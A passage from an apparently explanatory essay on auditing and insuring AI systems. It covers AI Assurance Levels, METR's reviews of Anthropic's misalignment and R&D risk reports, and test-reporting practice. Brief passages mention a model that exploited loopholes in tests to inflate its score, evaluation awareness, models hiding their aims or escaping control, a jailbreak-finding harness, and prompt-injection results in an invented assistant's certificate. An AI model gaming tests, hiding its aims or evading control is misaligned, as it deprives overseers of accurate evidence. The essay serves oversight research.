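*q* × min(*c*, *L*)

If an insurance policy has a limit of $10 billion and there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a $1 trillion loss, the expected annual claim is $100 million, but the expected annual harm is $10 billion. Halving the risk would save the insurer $50 million a year and everyone else almost $5 billion, so the insurer would reject many precautions that were well worth their cost to society. A higher limit would help, but insurers can't credibly cover more than they can pay.

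Insurers would also lack past losses to guide them. After ten years without a catastrophe, the chance of one could still be as high as 26 per cent a year, at 95 per cent confidence, the same bound as for the ten masks that never fooled a liveness detector. Insurers could use expert judgement and simulated attacks instead, but they would then face much the same measurement problem as an IVO.

The two proposals can also work together. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act would make independent verification a profession and let insurance markets develop around it. Insurers could rely on verifiers' reports and would have a reason to complain about bad ones. AIUC-1 already combines testing and insurance on a small scale. Insurance looks most useful for frequent, moderate harms, such as an agent leaking customers' data, because claims would soon show which certificates were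 reliable. For catastrophes, the government could keep private verifiers but assign them to developers and set their fees, as Gujarat did with auditors.

None of the schemes in the table takes that step, and none grades the depth of an examination, as the proposed AI Assurance Levels would.

| Scheme | Is the test suite fixed? | Who chooses and pays the examiner? | What does the examiner report? |
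|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No model tests; fixed requirements for management | The certified organisation | A certificate; the full report is normally private |
| AIUC-1 | Tests repeat at least quarterly; requirements also change | The agent's maker, from approved auditors | A certificate, valid for a year |
| SB 813 (California, law) | Each IVO proposes its own methods | The company under assessment may do both | No duty to publish findings |
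| AB 1405 (California, law) | No fixed suite; recognised industry standards where they exist | The law leaves this open and permits reasonable pay | A detailed report to the client, including limits |
| Connecticut pilot (law) | Each IVO proposes metrics and targets; reassessment after material changes | The law requires independence policies but does not assign IVOs | Verification status; IVOs also report to the attorney general |
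| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (bill) | Compliance with the developer's own framework | The developer | A detailed report, public with deletions |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO (bill) | The IVO's licensed plan, which must keep pace with technology | The developer, from licensed IVOs | A detailed report at least every six months, public with deletions |

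## Frontier AI audits that report levels of confidence

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to their conclusions, to show how deeply they looked and how confident they are. If one examiner spent three weeks sending prompts to an AI model, another spent a year inside the company that built it, and both concluded that the model was safe enough, a pass mark would hide the difference. The level does not grade safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards were very poor.

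The proposal covers frontier developers, whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company where possible, because an accurate finding about one product can still mislead. A developer may protect its public chatbot well but let its staff use a riskier version with fewer filters, or leave the model's files easy to steal.

### The four levels

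| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Scope | One system | One or more systems, and company practices | Any system, process or decision | The whole company, including its hardware |
| Reliance on the company's word | Heavy | Moderate; assumes no active deception | Low; assumes the monitoring tools work | Almost none |
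| Deception it can detect | None that is intentional | Cherry-picked test results | Most concealment | Nearly all, even by a determined company |
| Rough cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 | Now | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor sends prompts to several versions of a model, can switch off some of its filters, and reads a limited number of internal documents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, did a short study of roughly this kind on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 (METR, 2026). It ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and received a little extra information from Anthropic. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several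 weeks, but reported that the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

An AAL-2 auditor gathers more evidence directly, by repeating a sample of the company's own tests, interviewing staff about how they really make decisions, and checking that customers receive the model under examination. The last check is meant to catch the kind of substitution that Qihoo 360 made. The main weakness is that the auditor can miss problems in whatever it does not sample. If a company has 20 internal systems, one of them dangerous, and the auditor picks five at random, there is a 75 per cent chance of missing the dangerous one. If the company can steer the choice, the chance may be close to 100 per cent.

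At AAL-3 the auditor can spend years examining anything, with full access to the models and their training data. The auditor also checks *compute accounting*, the company's records of how it used its chips. If the chips could have done 100 units of work in a month and the records account for only 70, the auditor can ask whether the rest went into an undisclosed model.

AAL-4 is meant to convince even a party that expects the company to cheat, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty. Several independently selected teams would make unannounced inspections and take apart sample chips to look for tampering. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power.

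Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Their estimates of when AAL-3 and AAL-4 could be achieved depend on large investments starting soon, and they call their cost estimates very uncertain.

### Expiry, shopping and oversight

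Under the proposal, an audit's conclusion would stay valid only while its assumptions held. The auditor would list those assumptions, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system, and define which changes were big enough to require another review. After such a change, the conclusion would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had reviewed it. Auditors might examine a company's management once or twice a year, review each new release or serious incident as it happened, and use automated tools to monitor the model's behaviour continuously. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a big change. Accountants have thresholds for this, but AI auditors have not agreed on any.

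Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts that give every auditor the same access and reporting duties, to make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient one. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion.

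Auditors should also avoid depending on one client. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees can threaten the firm's independence. An auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to stay under 15 per cent, and there are few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher limit, which would weaken the protection for auditors' independence.

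They are less definite about who should pay. They want someone other than the company to fund AAL-3 audits, but they recommend no particular payment model, citing thin evidence. They call for urgent research, with progress by the end of 2026. The Gujarat experiment is some of the best evidence available, though measuring smoke is much simpler than auditing an AI developer.

A new non-profit body, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, would oversee the auditors. The United States created that board after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI body would write standards subject to government approval and inspect audits, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. At AAL-3, it would receive the full reports, including anything deleted from the public versions.

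The paper was co-written by people at organisations that might sell or perform these audits, including METR, the AI Underwriting Company and UL Solutions, which grew out of William Merrill's Underwriters' Laboratories. They have an obvious interest in a larger market for audits, though several of the proposals would also restrict how their employers earn money from it. Not every author endorses every claim.

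### METR's review of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. In it, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was low. The previous report had called this risk "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary.

That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

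If METR had only been able to choose between pass and fail, it would presumably have had to choose pass. Readers would not have learned how unsure it was, or that its agreement depended on a fact that was likely to change. Let *m* be the chance that a model is seriously misaligned, *k* the chance that such a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and *s* the chance that safeguards then fail to stop it. The overall risk is

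*m* × *k* × *s*

Here are two invented developers with the same risk today.

| | *m* | *k* | *s* | Risk now | Risk if *k* rises to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.15% | 13.5% |
| Developer B | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.15% | 0.2% |

Both developers would pass today, but Developer A is relying on its model's limited abilities. A capable enough successor would raise its risk 90-fold, even if nothing else changed. METR's explanation suggests that Anthropic's position in July was closer to A's than to B's, though METR did not estimate these numbers. Such a conclusion should therefore expire when the developer trains a substantially more capable model.

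The review was fairly light. METR relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and did not test the models for the review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or deleted any part but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. But METR had read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers cannot check that judgement against the examples.

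METR's access has varied. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), five days before the October review came out, that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news report, wrote that the team had six people and that Anthropic would have no veto over their risk analysis.

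The first results appeared in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger that AI will speed up AI research so much that people can't control it. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But it thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, a possibility that a single grade of "low" would also have hidden.

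The deeper access also made METR's reasoning harder for outsiders to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic deleted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and state whether they depended on deleted material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

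### How independent is METR?

METR is a non-profit funded by donations. As of 2025, it said it took no payment from developers for its evaluations, though companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had given it free model access and computing credits. It therefore has less to lose financially from an unfavourable report than a laboratory like iBeta, but it still needs developers to give it access to their models.

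Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges also quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to decline an audit.

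METR's published reviews suggest that it has some independence from Anthropic. In March 2026 METR (2026) objected that evaluation awareness might weaken Anthropic's evidence that a model was aligned. In May METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. In both cases Anthropic revised its work, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one. But where a developer can veto publication, readers see only the reviews it allowed, and these may make the evaluator look more independent than it is. Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, but the FRONTIER Act would make access compulsory for the largest developers.

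More access would not solve every problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that the science is too immature for auditors to verify much. She says that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An AAL-3 auditor could establish that a company had hidden nothing and still not know whether its model was safe. The four levels mainly measure how well an audit guards against deception by the company, but a model that hides its aims may deceive both the company and the auditor.

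### What counts as the system

An audit also has to identify exactly what the examiner tested. A model's name is not enough, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). A modern model works inside a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. A model may finish a long task with one harness but never with another.

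Test results also depend on how much computing the model is allowed to use. OpenAI cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models attacked a simulated computer network. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million *tokens*, the small pieces of text a model processes, improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. A report based on the lower limit would have understated what an attacker with more money could do. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound.

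Test settings also affect the results of safeguard tests. When the institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, they built a custom harness that kept the successful trick and reused it throughout a long task. A tester who only typed the same request into a chat window might have overestimated the safeguards.

The tester must also check how the model got its score. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. It later found that the model had exploited loopholes in some of the tests, and when METR stopped counting those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

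OpenAI therefore wants reports to specify the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards and computing budget, and the checks for misleading results. OpenAI has a stake in how others test its products, and it asks evaluators testing its models' capabilities to run at least one test with Codex, its own coding tool. That is a sensible minimum because many customers use Codex, as long as evaluators remain free to try something better. The guidance does not settle how to test for misalignment.

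### A certificate, rewritten

Suppose an invented company, Ledgerline, sells an AI assistant that reads invoices and pays suppliers. Its certificate might state only that "Ledgerline Assistant has passed the Prompt Injection Security Assessment" and is valid for a year. A fuller statement of the same work could look like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| Version | Ledgerline Assistant 4.2, with its standard model, reasoning setting and filters. It can read email and pay up to $500 without approval. |
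| Level of assurance | Limited. Four weeks in March, with no access to the model's internals. |
| Saved attacks | 6 of 1,200 succeeded, or 0.5% (95% interval: 0.2% to 1.1%). |
| Adaptive attacks | Two teams spent 80 hours each on 40 scenarios and succeeded in 9, or 22.5% (11% to 38%). |
| Harm caused | All 9 successes revealed suppliers' details. None sent money to the wrong account (0 of 40; upper bound 7%). |
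| Genuine requests refused | 18 of 600, or 3% (1.8% to 4.7%). |
| Accepted on the company's word | Customers receive the tested version. Ledgerline did not record the test prompts. |
| Not examined | Payments above $500, voice commands, dishonest employees. |
| Earlier attempts | In January, version 4.1 sent money to the wrong account in 2 of the same 40 scenarios. Ledgerline then changed a filter. |
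| Who chose and paid | Ledgerline did both. Its fee was 12% of the examiner's income last year. |
| Expiry | 30 September, or earlier if Ledgerline changes the model, filters, tools or payment limit, or if anyone demonstrates an attack that misdirects a payment. |

A business that wants the assistant to pay bills of $50,000 can see that nobody tested it on bills that large. A business that must keep its suppliers' details secret would probably choose a different assistant. A careful reader would also notice that Ledgerline knew the 40 scenarios before it changed the filter, so the improvement since January may not extend to other attacks. The upper bound of 7 per cent also doesn't allow for a stronger team of attackers, who might have found a way to misdirect a payment.

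### Cost, secrecy and the habit of reading for a pass

A $1 million audit would be about 0.01 per cent of the $10 billion in AI spending that would put a developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. The same audit would take 20 per cent of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $5 million, so AAL-2 makes little sense for most companies that sell AI products. A statement like Ledgerline's adds much less to the cost, because the examiner has already collected nearly everything in it.

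Time and expertise may be harder to find than money. If an audit takes four months and the developer releases a model every two months, the auditor will always be at least one model behind unless some checks run continuously. Also, while six METR staff are examining one company, they cannot examine another.

Confidentiality is a serious objection to publishing all the evidence, because some details of a model's safeguards would help attackers and some details of its training would help competitors. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a shortened report and giving the full one to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators. Otherwise, a company could hire a friendly evaluator and few people could tell. A second evaluator with the same access could check redacted evidence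 without publishing it, much as engineering colleges re-measured factories' pollution in Gujarat. METR states which of its conclusions depend on redacted evidence, which takes almost no effort and at least warns readers.

The hardest objection to answer is that people will treat any grade as a pass. A purchasing manager may ask only whether a supplier has "AAL-2", and suppliers will advertise accordingly. As with the assurance levels for certified chips, the level describes only the examination, but buyers may take a higher level to mean a safer product. A developer whose auditor found serious faults could then truthfully advertise an AAL-3 audit. Contracts could forbid companies from advertising the level without the auditor's main conclusion beside it.

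If a law or a large customer required a risk rating of "low", auditors would feel pressure to write "low", as Gujarat's auditors reported readings just under the legal limit. Publishing the measurements would let others see when the rating did not match them, though the pressure would remain. Buyers can also set requirements for particular lines of the statement instead of the overall grade. A bank could refuse any assistant whose examiners had not tried adaptive attacks, and have software check daily that the bank was still running the version in the statement.
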